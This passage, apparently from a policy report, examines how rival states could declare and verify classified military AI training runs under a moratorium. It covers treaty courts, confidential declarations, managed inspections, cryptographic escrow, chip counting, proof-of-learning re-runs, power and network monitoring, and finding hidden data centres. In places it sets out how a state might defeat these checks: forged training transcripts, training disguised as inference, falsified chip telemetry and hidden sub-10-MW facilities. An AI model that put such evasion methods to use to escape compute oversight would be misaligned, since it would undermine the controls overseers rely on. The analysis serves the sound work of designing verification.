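| Djibouti v. France | January 2006 | June 2008 | 28 | 4 |
| Traffic in Transit | September 2016 | April 2019 | 30 | 5 |
| Philippines v. China | January 2013 | July 2016 | 41 | 6 |
| Whaling in the Antarctic | May 2010 | March 2014 | 46 | 7 |
| American steel tariffs (China's complaint) | April 2018 | December 2022 | 56 | 9 |

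The comparison makes the courts look more effective than they are. With 100,000 chips, A could finish about 40 such runs in the time the quickest case in the table took. The rulings on steel and Saudi piracy also never became binding.

Delay does more harm in a dispute over training than in one over trade or whaling. Japan killed nearly 800 minke whales while Australia's case was pending, but the Court could still stop future hunts under the same programme. A trade panel can ask a government to lift a tariff that is still in force. A training run, however, may be over before the judges meet, and one run may be all the state wanted. A court could order the state to delete the model, but inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy survived.

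Some courts can act faster by issuing interim orders before they decide a case. The law-of-the-sea tribunal ordered Russia to release the Ukrainian sailors 39 days after Ukraine asked for it. In March 2022 the ICJ took less than three weeks to order Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine. Russia freed the sailors in a prisoner exchange about three months after the tribunal's order, but it ignored the ICJ's order.

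If the treaty required 120 days' notice, as the composite clause above does, judges could issue an interim order before A started its run. They would only need to decide whether to delay the run while they determined whether it was lawful. WTO panels cannot issue interim orders, so a moratorium treaty would have to give its judges that power. It would also have to ensure that the notice contained enough information for the judges to act on, although a ministry planning a classified run would want to disclose as little as possible.

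## Declaring classified training runs in confidence

A ministry might disclose more about a classified run if it could control who saw the details. It could give them to an international inspectorate, give them directly to the rival government, or put them in a sealed record opened only if there is a dispute. All three options keep the information from the public, but they differ in how much the rival learns and can verify.

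### What a declaration would give away

A basic declaration would state the site, the number of chips, the total FLOP, the dates and a broad class of purpose, such as "cyber defence". Scher and colleagues would also require the state to hand over its training code and data. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008), written for officials who handle chemical declarations, bases an item's sensitivity mainly on how much damage its disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone else. By that test, some items in a training declaration are far more sensitive than others.

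| Item | Why an inspector wants it | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Site | To know where to go | Where to aim a cyberattack or a missile |
| Number and type of chips | To set an upper bound on the run | The programme's capacity, and which hardware flaws to exploit |
| Total FLOP | To compare with the ceiling | How ambitious the model is |
| Dates | To be there during the run | When to sabotage it, and when the model will be ready |
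| Class of purpose | To apply a purpose test | Which weakness worries the armed forces |
| Training code and data | To look for forbidden methods | How to train a similar model, and whom the state spies on |

The items in a declaration reveal more together than separately. Suppose Country A tells Country B only that its navy will use 8,000 H100 chips for 183 days. B can calculate that the run will use at most about 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If A adds that the total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, B also learns that A's engineers get 40% of the theoretical speed out of their chips, which is a fair measure of their skill. Declaring only a vague class of purpose also hides little if the data centre is next to a submarine school.

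Hiding the FLOP total would therefore protect A only slightly. The most sensitive secrets are the run's detailed purpose and its data. The site is the hardest item to handle, because inspectors need to know it and it is also what a saboteur most wants to know.

### Two MIRI drafts with opposite rules

MIRI has published two draft treaties that differ on who should see a declaration. One is Scher and colleagues' agreement of November 2025, and the other accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both set the same training limits and require states to report medium-sized runs in advance. An exempt military run would be larger, but drafters could apply either draft's reporting rule to it.

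Under Article IV of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the report of a planned training run goes to an international agency, which keeps it confidential. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, though the agency can extend the deadline. The agency shares information only if it decides that the declared run violates the treaty. It must then give every party enough information to determine whether there was a violation.

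Declaring a run to the agency in confidence protects A's site and methods from B as long as A obeys the rules. It also treats France and India the same as the United States and China. But B cannot compare A's declaration with what its own satellites and spies have found, so if the agency's staff overlook a discrepancy, nobody else can notice it. The agency would also hold the training code of every reporting state, making it an exceptionally attractive target for hackers. And a finding of violation would send A's secrets to every party, not only to B, so A would resist it as hard as it could, and a cautious agency might put off making one.

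Article IV(2)(f) of the November agreement has the technical body share information about declared runs with the United States and China. Article X(4) requires it to give those two governments everything it receives or generates, including inspection results and chip registers. The body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Both governments will probably insist on reaching their own conclusions, as Scher and colleagues believe. Each could check the other's declaration against its own intelligence rather than rely on an international official's judgement.

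A declaration could pass A's most efficient training methods to B, the state most able to use them, which is the opposite of what a moratorium is for. Other members would be even worse off. India, for example, would send its declarations to Washington and Beijing with no right to see theirs.

Article X(4) also conflicts with other parts of the draft. The technical body has to protect the identities of whistleblowers, but if it passes on everything it receives, an American contractor's report about a secret American run will reach the American government. The body may also hold copies of trained models, and passing those on would conflict with another article, under which parties will not gain access to models they did not train. Scher and colleagues presumably mean the specific protections to prevail, though they don't state this in the text.

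Governments with informants would have a similar worry. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that states often know about other countries' violations but keep quiet for fear of exposing their sources, and that an international body with a good confidentiality system can persuade them to share. A French spy service with a source inside an American laboratory would be unlikely to tell a body that forwarded everything to Washington. The draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is better on this point, because Article X requires the agency to protect state secrets it receives and no clause obliges it to pass them to particular governments.

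### Telling the rival directly

The United States and the Soviet Union told each other a great deal about their nuclear forces under the START treaty of 1991. The day they signed it, they also agreed separately to exchange the coordinates and site diagrams of their bases, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*. The Soviet side had insisted that this separate agreement be classified.

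Each government had 30 days after signature to hand over a scale diagram of every site that inspectors might visit. According to the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists, a diagram had to show the boundary, the road and rail entrances, and reference points with coordinates. For grouped silos, coordinates to the nearest minute (within about a mile) were enough. If an inspecting state could not tell two facilities apart at that resolution, it could ask for more detail.

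Under New START, the United States and Russia each saw all the data the other declared, but secrecy rules kept some of it from the public and third countries. Washington would release the unclassified part of the twice-yearly data exchange on request, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange* (2011). Either side could publish data about its own forces, but coordinates, site diagrams and the identifiers of individual weapons stayed secret unless both agreed to release them, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Where is the New START data* (2011).

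START is a good precedent for exchanging the locations and chip counts of data centres, but a poor one for exchanging training code. Satellites had already photographed the silos, so the exchange mostly confirmed what each side knew, and rivals would similarly know about most large data centres. Disclosing a location could also be riskier than it was under START. A country that revealed its silos still had submarines at sea, whereas the declaring state might have only one exempt facility, and cutting power to it would stop the run.

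A direct exchange of data lasts only as long as both governments want it to. Russia stopped sending New START data in 2023. *U.S. Release of Nuclear Data Promotes New START Transparency Amid Nuclear Tension* (Teasdale, 2023) describes this as an attempt to make Washington stop sending aid to Ukraine. The United States published its own figures that May, but it could not publish Russia's. The treaty expired in February 2026. If a moratorium relied on rivals informing each other, a dispute unrelated to AI could end the declarations.

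### How inspectorates keep secrets

The chemical weapons inspectorate mixes the two approaches. Its rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is as binding as the convention's articles. A state can mark anything it submits as confidential. The Director-General must also treat unmarked information as confidential when a leak could reasonably be expected to do harm. Staff may see only what their jobs require. A state gets 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see its secrets, and employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The secretariat tries to store information in a form that does not identify the facility. Photographs and plans that inspectors need at only one facility can stay locked up there.

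The secretariat still routinely gives each state's initial and yearly declarations to the other parties, including rivals, and they must protect them at the level of secrecy they carry. The information it withholds is mostly what its inspectors happen to see on site. Inspectors may not record anything unrelated to compliance, and their reports may contain only relevant facts.

If an OPCW employee leaks confidential information, the Director-General investigates and punishes the employee, and in serious cases can waive the employee's legal immunity. The OPCW is not liable, so a state that loses a secret cannot claim compensation from it. That may be tolerable to a chemical company worried about a process it has patented. A navy would care more about prevention, since a rival that learned a training method could still use it after the leaker was punished.

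Nuclear safeguards are closer to the book's draft. The IAEA's model agreement forbids the agency to give one state's information to another, except that its Board of Governors may receive the details it needs. States can also have inspectors study especially sensitive designs on the state's own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. This would suit training code well, and Scher and colleagues already forbid inspectors to remove storage devices from a training site. But the Board consists of 35 governments, and some of them may be rivals of the state whose details it receives.

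### Managed access to a suspected site

Inspectors who doubt a declaration have to inspect the site, and the host will want to hide things unrelated to the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this through managed access, which Part X of the verification annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site sets out hour by hour. Nobody from the accusing or accused state may serve on the inspection team, though the accusing state may send an observer.

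The host learns which site the inspectors want to visit at least 12 hours before they land. If it disputes the boundary of the inspection, it can propose another, but it must still bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing and let them inside within 108 hours. While they wait, the inspectors can watch the exits and search departing vehicles, again under managed access. Once inside, they must start with the least intrusive methods they find acceptable.

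The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to testing for particular banned substances. It can let the inspectors choose a random sample of buildings to enter, and in exceptional cases admit only a single inspector to a room. But it must allow as much access as it can, and it may not use national security to hide a violation. If it keeps inspectors out of somewhere, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer their suspicions by other means, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting them look in from the doorway.

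This bargain would have to change for a data centre. A chemical inspector loses little when a site logs off its computers, but an AI inspector needs to know what the computers were doing. An operator can also wipe a disk, whereas chemicals leave traces on walls and in soil. In 108 hours, 8,000 chips could finish a run slightly above the moratorium's ordinary limit, and the operator could delete the evidence of an earlier run in far less time.

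The exit checks have a similar weakness, because they exempt people leaving on foot or in private cars. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes in 16-bit form and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Someone could also send it out by cable. Scher and colleagues partly address this by requiring access within 24 hours and allowing searches of people as well as vehicles.

Because governments have avoided challenge inspections, nobody knows how well managed access would work against a determined state. It is still the best available model for letting a host protect one secret while answering questions about another. A version for AI would have to bar the host from concealing certain records, such as power use and chip activity.

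### When inspectors spy or leak

The worst breach of trust happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons, but Iraq obstructed it. According to Time, the inspectors, eager to do their jobs, turned from monitoring to spying to find the hidden stocks. The American government later admitted installing equipment to intercept coded messages from Iraqi security services.

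In March 1999 the Washington Post reported a second operation, which Springer summarises in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and hid antennas in it that picked up conversations between Iraqi commanders. The operation was unrelated to banned weapons. UNSCOM reportedly did not know about it, and its past and present heads denied any knowledge. At least two other technicians on the camera system worked for the CIA, according to the newspaper's account in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. A White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not discuss whether it had concealed the operation from the commission.

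That month a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors where possible, rather than experts lent by governments. Scher and colleagues propose almost the reverse, with American and Chinese representatives inside each other's training sites. Those inspectors would work openly for their governments, so nobody would mistake them for neutral officials. But the host would assume they were spies and show them as little as possible. Measuring equipment poses the same problem as the cameras in Baghdad, and A would want to take apart any device B supplied.

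Later disputes have been about leaks. In 2019, internal OPCW documents that cast doubt on its findings about a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, became public. An investigation for the OPCW concluded that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality, but their supporters regarded them as whistleblowers. A moratorium would have the same trouble distinguishing whistleblowing from breaches of confidentiality, especially under a draft that protects people who report violations. Iran has accused the IAEA of exposing nuclear scientists who were later assassinated, which the agency has denied. The IAEA, in turn, reported in 2025 that Iran had collected and analysed the agency's confidential documents.

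These cases suggest that a defence ministry will plan for its declaration leaking to the rival, and will leave out anything it could not accept the rival knowing. They don't show that confidential inspection is hopeless, because thousands of routine visits produce no scandal.

### A record that the state seals itself

The ministry could avoid trusting anyone by keeping the declaration and giving its rival a way to check that the ministry hasn't altered it. Philippe, Glaser and Felten devised a cryptographic escrow to do this in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, with North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites, and North Korea feared that the list would become a list of targets if the talks failed.

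The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different string. With a sound function, nobody can feasibly recover the text from the string or find two texts that produce the same string.

Suppose that A plans four exempt runs in a year at its 8,000-chip facility, under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP.

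| Run | Class of purpose | FLOP | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detecting break-ins | 4 × 10^25 | 146 |
| 2 | Detecting forged orders | 3 × 10^25 | 110 |
| 3 | Defence against drones | 2 × 10^25 | 73 |
| 4 | Repairing software | 0.5 × 10^25 | 18 |

A seals the record in four steps.

1. It writes an entry for each run and adds a long secret random number to each entry. It also includes a number that B has just supplied, which proves that the record is not an old one.
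2. It hashes each entry separately, which gives four strings: H1, H2, H3 and H4.
3. It joins H1 to H2 and hashes the pair to get H12, then does the same with H3 and H4 to get H34.
4. It joins H12 to H34 and hashes them to get the top string, which it gives to B.

B now has a string of 64 characters, from which it can learn nothing about the runs. When run 3 is due for inspection, A sends B the entry for run 3 with its random number, together with H4 and H12. B hashes the entry to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, then combines that with H12. If the result matches the top string, run 3 was in the original record exactly as A now describes it. B still knows nothing about the other three runs.

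Suppose A then uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP on run 3 instead of 2 × 10^25. The year's total would rise to 10.5 × 10^25, above the ceiling. A could not hide the excess by lowering the entry for run 1, because the new entry would produce a different H1 and a different top string.

Without the secret random numbers, B could guess the contents of a declaration by hashing the possibilities. If B knew the site and the chips, it might have to try 365 start dates, 1,000 possible FLOP totals and ten classes of purpose, or 3.65 million combinations, which a laptop could hash in seconds. Since neither government is likely to trust the other's choice of hash function, Philippe and colleagues suggest combining one from each side in a way that stays secure as long as either function does.

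An entry can also have layers. A could reveal the dates, chips and FLOP 120 days before a run, so that B has time to object, and keep the detailed purpose sealed. If B later took A to court, the judges could open the sealed layer and see that the navy had not invented its purpose after B complained. An entry that stayed entirely sealed until a dispute arose would be much less useful, because B would not know there was a run to object to.

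B would rather choose which entries to open. If one of the four is false and B picks two at random, it has an even chance of picking the false one. If A sets the order, A will put the false entry last. A study from UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests using public random-number generators to choose which missile silos a state must show to be empty. B also cannot add up the four totals until it has seen them all. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, would add zero-knowledge proofs, so that a state could show it was within a limit without opening the entries.

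A fifth run that A left out is a bigger problem. For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues divide the map into 151,200 points and give each an entry that records what is there or that nothing is. If American analysts suspect a building, they name its coordinates and North Korea has to open that entry. An unlisted site needs a special inspection straight away, while a listed one can wait for its scheduled inspection. A moratorium could similarly use one entry for each week at each facility. If B saw A's power use jump in week 30, it could ask for that week's entry, and A could not then add a run that it had previously denied.

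### True and false declarations

A government that intends to obey the ceiling may still refuse to declare its runs if the declaration would give rivals a target or a training method. A trustworthy inspectorate or a sealed record removes much of that objection, but neither prevents a government that intends to break the ceiling from making a false declaration. If A declares 5 × 10^25 FLOP and uses twice as much, an agency will protect the false figure and an escrow will preserve it. At most, a sealed record prevents A from quietly correcting the figure once evidence against it appears.

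Evidence that a declaration is false has to come from outside the declaration. Iraq denied for years that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme. It admitted the programme in July 1995, after UNSCOM confronted it with records showing that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. If Iraq had sealed its declarations in escrow, inspectors could have proved exactly what it had claimed and when, but they would still have needed the import records to know that the claim was false.

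## Proving a claim about a classified run without revealing the run

Country B would want evidence as independent as UNSCOM's import records before it believed Country A about the navy's model for detecting AI-directed break-ins, but A will refuse any check that exposes the model, its data or its training methods. How much B can find out depends on which of three claims it wants A to prove:

- Size: the run stayed within its limit.
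- Kind: A trained the sort of model it declared, on the sort of data it declared.
- Completeness: A carried out no other run above the limit.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem similarly but splits completeness in two. A could run undeclared training at a data centre that B knows about or at one that B has never found, and B would need different methods to catch each.

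### What inspectors learned from nuclear warheads

Arms-control experts first faced this problem when they tried to verify that nuclear warheads were being dismantled. An inspector needs to know that a sealed container holds a real warhead, not a dummy, but the measurements that would prove it can also reveal how to build a warhead.

Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a good detector can identify the isotopes in a container and their proportions. An information barrier, a sealed box around the detector and its computer, hides these details from the inspector. The computer compares the measurement with thresholds that both sides have agreed on, and the inspector sees only a green or red light.

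The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this technique from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative, so that the IAEA could monitor plutonium from weapons while it was still in classified shapes. Their tests checked whether a container held plutonium, whether it was weapon-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed minimum. Experts developed the equipment and a model agreement, but the two governments never put them into practice.

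British and Norwegian experts began rehearsing a warhead inspection in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear-armed state and the British played foreign inspectors. The two teams used a radioactive cobalt source instead of plutonium and jointly designed an information barrier. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on getting inspectors into sensitive buildings.

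A green light proves only that the object passes the agreed tests. A state could put the right amount of plutonium in a container that had never held a warhead. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a stricter test in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their protocol compares each warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors have chosen, for example by picking a deployed missile at random.

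A beam of neutrons passes through the object to a bank of detectors. Normally the counts would form an image of the warhead, much like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count equal to the number of neutrons the reference warhead would block at that point. Suppose 1,000 neutrons would reach a detector with nothing in the way, and the reference warhead lets 300 through. The host preloads the detector with 700, and a matching warhead brings the total to 1,000. The other detectors also end at about 1,000, so the inspector sees no image. A dummy that let 450 neutrons through would bring the total to 1,150, showing the inspector that it didn't match the reference warhead.

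The host could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a dummy. To deter this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the object under test. A set made for a dummy has an even chance of being used on the real warhead, where it would give the wrong totals. A cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected for five rounds. Researchers later demonstrated the method on patterns of metal cubes, though not on warheads.

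A training run has no reference copy, but unlike a warhead, it consists of arithmetic, so someone else can repeat part of it and check whether the answer matches. The difficulty is finding a machine that both sides trust to do this.

### Why each side suspects the other's equipment

If B built the measuring device, A would suspect it of spying, as with the cameras in Baghdad. If A built it, B would worry that a hidden signal could turn the light green. B would want to take the device apart after the inspection, but A would not let it leave because its memory might hold A's secrets. One solution is to make several identical devices and let B randomly pick one for the inspection and others to dismantle. Glaser and colleagues avoid most of the problem by using detectors that have no electronics, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles.

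Baker and colleagues suggest similar precautions for sensors in data centres. Both countries would use the same simple, openly published design. Country A would scan the devices for additions and limit how much data they could send, while Country B would rely on seals that reveal tampering.

Establishing trust in an AI chip is much harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Many current AI chips support confidential computing, which lets an agreed program process data without revealing the data to the other party. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined. However, Baker and colleagues expect that hackers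 could defeat current versions, and note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that current versions also do not yet support workloads spread over several AI chips, while frontier training takes hundreds or thousands.

Many proposals therefore move the checking to a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers separate from the ones under inspection. B would supply and guard the machines so that A could not falsify the results. A would control the surrounding room, block signals and search people as they left, so that only the agreed answer got out. Baker and colleagues list building such a cluster among the remaining tasks.

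### Counting chips to limit the size of a run

Chip counting needs the least new technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre, record serial numbers and install cameras to check that no chips leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that this could begin immediately if governments allowed physical access. It also describes chips that report their own location by exchanging timed signals with servers around the world. These would reduce the need for visits, but a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake the chip's location.

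B could calculate from A's declaration that 8,000 chips can perform at most about 1.25 × 10^26 operations in 183 days in 16-bit arithmetic. According to Baker and colleagues, training commonly achieves around half of the theoretical speed, which would bring the total to 6.3 × 10^25. This is well below A's ceiling of 10^26, so B can be fairly confident, without seeing any of the code, that the run stayed within its limit. Lower-precision arithmetic would weaken this conclusion. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty body restrict the precision and speed at which chips operate, which would help restore B's confidence.

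The same numbers are much weaker evidence against a second run on the same chips. State A declared 5 × 10^25 operations, but at half their theoretical speed the chips could have done 1.25 × 10^25 more, which is over 12 times the moratorium's ordinary limit. The difference may mean that A trained another model, or that its engineers wrote slow software. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help an honest state reach the efficiency they expect of it. But then B would be teaching A's navy to train models faster, which would work against B's interests and the treaty's purpose.

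### Snapshots of a model during training

To find out what the chips were doing, inspectors need a record that A could not have written afterwards. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes using the model itself as that record. Its parameters change throughout training, and their values at any moment depend on everything that happened earlier in the run.

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) pauses the work and copies the part of the model in its memory. A keeps the copy, and B later has access only to its hash, the same kind of short string that seals a declaration in a cryptographic escrow.
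2. A also keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, its data in order and full copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives B hashes of these too.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, A has to produce the transcript of the run that created it.
5. The two sides check the transcript on a trusted cluster, where A reveals the actual data. B learns only whether it passes.

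The number of chips that inspectors need to examine depends on the size of the run they are looking for. Suppose A has another data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and says the chips only run existing models. By Shavit's formula, inspectors would have to examine about 630 chips a month to have a 90% chance of catching a run of at least twice the 10^24 limit. This assumes that each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, the work would take eight inspectors.

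Worldwide monitoring would take many more people. Shavit estimates that it would take 232 inspectors for runs of about 10^25 FLOP and 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The draft treaties' limit is ten times lower, so it would require about ten times as many inspections.

This method needs firmware that many existing chips lack. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor that could take the snapshots instead. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Shavit says that inspectors cannot easily distinguish training from scientific work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. If a nuclear weapons laboratory simulates warheads on AI chips, this exemption could cover most of the hardware that worries a rival.

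### Re-running random pieces of the run

A might give B a false transcript, and repeating the whole run to check it would take as much computation as the original. Shavit therefore adapts a method called proof-of-learning. The inspectors pick two consecutive saved copies of the model at random, load the earlier one onto the trusted cluster and repeat the training between them. The result should be very close to the later copy but not identical, because small rounding differences build up even when the same chips repeat the same work.

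Suppose A divides its run into 10,000 segments and 1% of the records are false. A randomly chosen segment is genuine with probability 0.99, and 300 such segments are all genuine with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. B therefore has a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment in 300 re-runs. The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- B chooses the segments at random, after A has committed to its records. If A can predict the choices, the calculation is worthless.
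- Every false segment fails when B re-runs it. If only half fail, the chance of finding one falls to 78%, and B needs about 600 re-runs to get back to 95%.
- Every genuine segment passes. If one in 1,000 fails because of rounding differences, 300 re-runs will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time.
- The choices are independent. If B never picks the same segment twice, its chances are slightly better.

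The calculation says nothing about runs that A left out of the records.

Whether 1% is a small enough error depends on the size of the run. For A's run, 1% is 5 × 10^23 operations, half the ordinary limit, and 2% would equal a whole forbidden run. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it. With that many checks, B would repeat nearly a third of A's run.

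Even 300 re-runs take a lot of computation. Each segment takes A's 8,000 chips 26 minutes, so repeating 300 of them takes 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 44 days on a trusted cluster with 1,000 chips. The check would exceed the training limit unless the treaty exempted it. A could divide the run into 100,000 shorter segments, which would reduce the work by a factor of ten, but it would have to save ten times as many copies of the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, the copies would take up at least 200,000 terabytes.

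A more serious problem is that nobody has proved that the tests will catch false transcripts. The existing tests are heuristics that catch the forgeries researchers have thought of. Shavit would make A commit to its settings and data before training starts, and let inspectors keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does. Both measures help, but a government with excellent engineers might still find a forgery that passes.

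### Checking what kind of run it was

The transcript contains the information B needs to check the kind of run A declared. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof-of-training-data as any procedure that lets a developer convince someone else which data produced a model. One of the paper's methods makes the developer commit in advance to the random numbers used in training. Another relies on a model's temporary memorization of recent training data, which makes it perform unusually well on that data. If A claims that the model had just been trained on a set of network records, the copy saved at that point should perform better on those records than on similar ones not yet used in training.

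In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of forgeries, including all the known attacks on proof-of-learning. But Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have run only a few such experiments and that new attacks are possible. The methods are also less well suited to models that learn by trial and error, such as a naval model that practises against simulated intruders. Much of the data for such a model does not exist until the run is under way, so the developer cannot commit to it beforehand.

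Once B accepts the transcript, a program on the trusted cluster can measure, for example, how much of the data is computer code, how much of the training used trial and error, or how well the finished model does on an agreed test of hacking skill. A can inspect the program in advance and limit its output to pass or fail.

An agreed test can establish that a run matched a technical description, but the treaty will probably define exempt runs by their purpose. A good defensive model might fail a test that limits hacking skill, while an offensive model might pass a test that ignores it. Baker and colleagues also treat choosing technical rules as a separate problem from verifying them. If a moratorium requires proof that a run is exempt, it should therefore define exempt runs by properties a program can measure.

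### Power and network measurements

Sensors can give evidence about a chip's work without reading its code. When a model trains, the chips repeatedly stop to update its parameters, which makes their current rise and fall in a recognisable pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured this current with an external probe. They made 930 five-second recordings of chips running 17 openly available language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

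This is one of the best working demonstrations so far, but it was a laboratory experiment. If 100,000 chips were all running inference and the errors fell evenly across the types of work, a single reading of each would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips, while 1,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in a month. Repeated readings would help if the errors were random, but not if the software always mistook a particular program for training. Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings in which they disguised training as inference. The 97% figure comes only from the ordinary recordings, but a military that was cheating would disguise its training.

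Other researchers look for the same pattern in other measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already produce about themselves, and tests them on 93 training programs, 59 of them disguised. This requires no new sensors, but Gargiulo and Kulp warn that the chips' operator can falsify such readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) records the current supplied to an NVIDIA H200 chip, including while training is hidden within declared inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers the power draw of a whole data centre. A single meter there would be much less intrusive than a sensor on every chip, but the study's power data come from a mathematical model, not a real site.

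Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measurements alone can reliably classify work when a government is trying to deceive the inspectors. They are more hopeful about restricting the network. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips answering questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let chips communicate quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with anything outside their group. The chips could still run existing models, but many groups could not efficiently train one together. A could accept this restriction without showing anyone its code.

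Inspectors could also record network traffic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) proposes "digital perimeters" that would commit a data centre to a record of its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues build on this idea by designing a gateway for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic, and an optical splitter sends the hashes to both countries, so B receives them directly and A can see that B is receiving nothing else. B can later ask A to explain a random sample of the traffic in a secure facility. The design doesn't require both countries to trust any one processor in the gateway.

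Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they have published a specification, not a test. The gateway would make it hard to send a finished model out through the cables, but it would not stop a hidden run, and it depends on inspectors making sure there is no other way out. It may work better for a company that sells access to a model over the internet than for a navy that uses its model in the building where it was trained.

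### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could in principle replace the trusted cluster. A would publish a short mathematical proof that it had trained a committed model according to the rules, and B could check the proof on its own computers without learning anything about the model. Generating such proofs currently takes far too much computation to be practical for frontier training.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports some of the latest proving times. A proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second for a passage of 512 tokens. But the proof covers only an evaluation of the finished model, not the training steps that updated its parameters. It can therefore show how a committed model performs on a test that B chooses afterwards, but not how much computation A used to train it or what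 else A trained.

The proof would also cost far more for a run of A's size. A 13-billion-parameter model needs about 1.3 × 10^13 operations to process 512 tokens, which an H100 can do in roughly a thirtieth of a second, so proving the calculation probably takes thousands of times as long as doing it. A's run is about 4 trillion times larger than that calculation. Even if researchers made the proofs 1,000 times cheaper, the proof would still cost the navy more than the model.

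Few of the methods in this section are ready for use between rival states. Scher and Thiergart say that most of those they studied would take years of research and development, although physical access can often make up for missing technology. Classified sites are less willing to grant physical access than anything else. A commercial data centre could admit inspectors now, until better sensors are ready, but a defence ministry that wants to keep inspectors out needs the technology before its runs can be verified.

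### Runs that nobody declared

The completeness problem is that A could still be training another model in a building that B has not found, even if all these methods work perfectly.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a hidden facility could be. Satellites can usually find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one open study, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Large sites stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment. The table combines these estimates with the time each facility would need to reach the moratorium's limit when running at 40% of its theoretical speed.

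| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Satellites can usually find it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | Cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues were more confident that intelligence services could find sites of around 10,000. The difference may be partly due to secret capabilities, which open research cannot measure. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold of 10,000 is based on a single open analysis.

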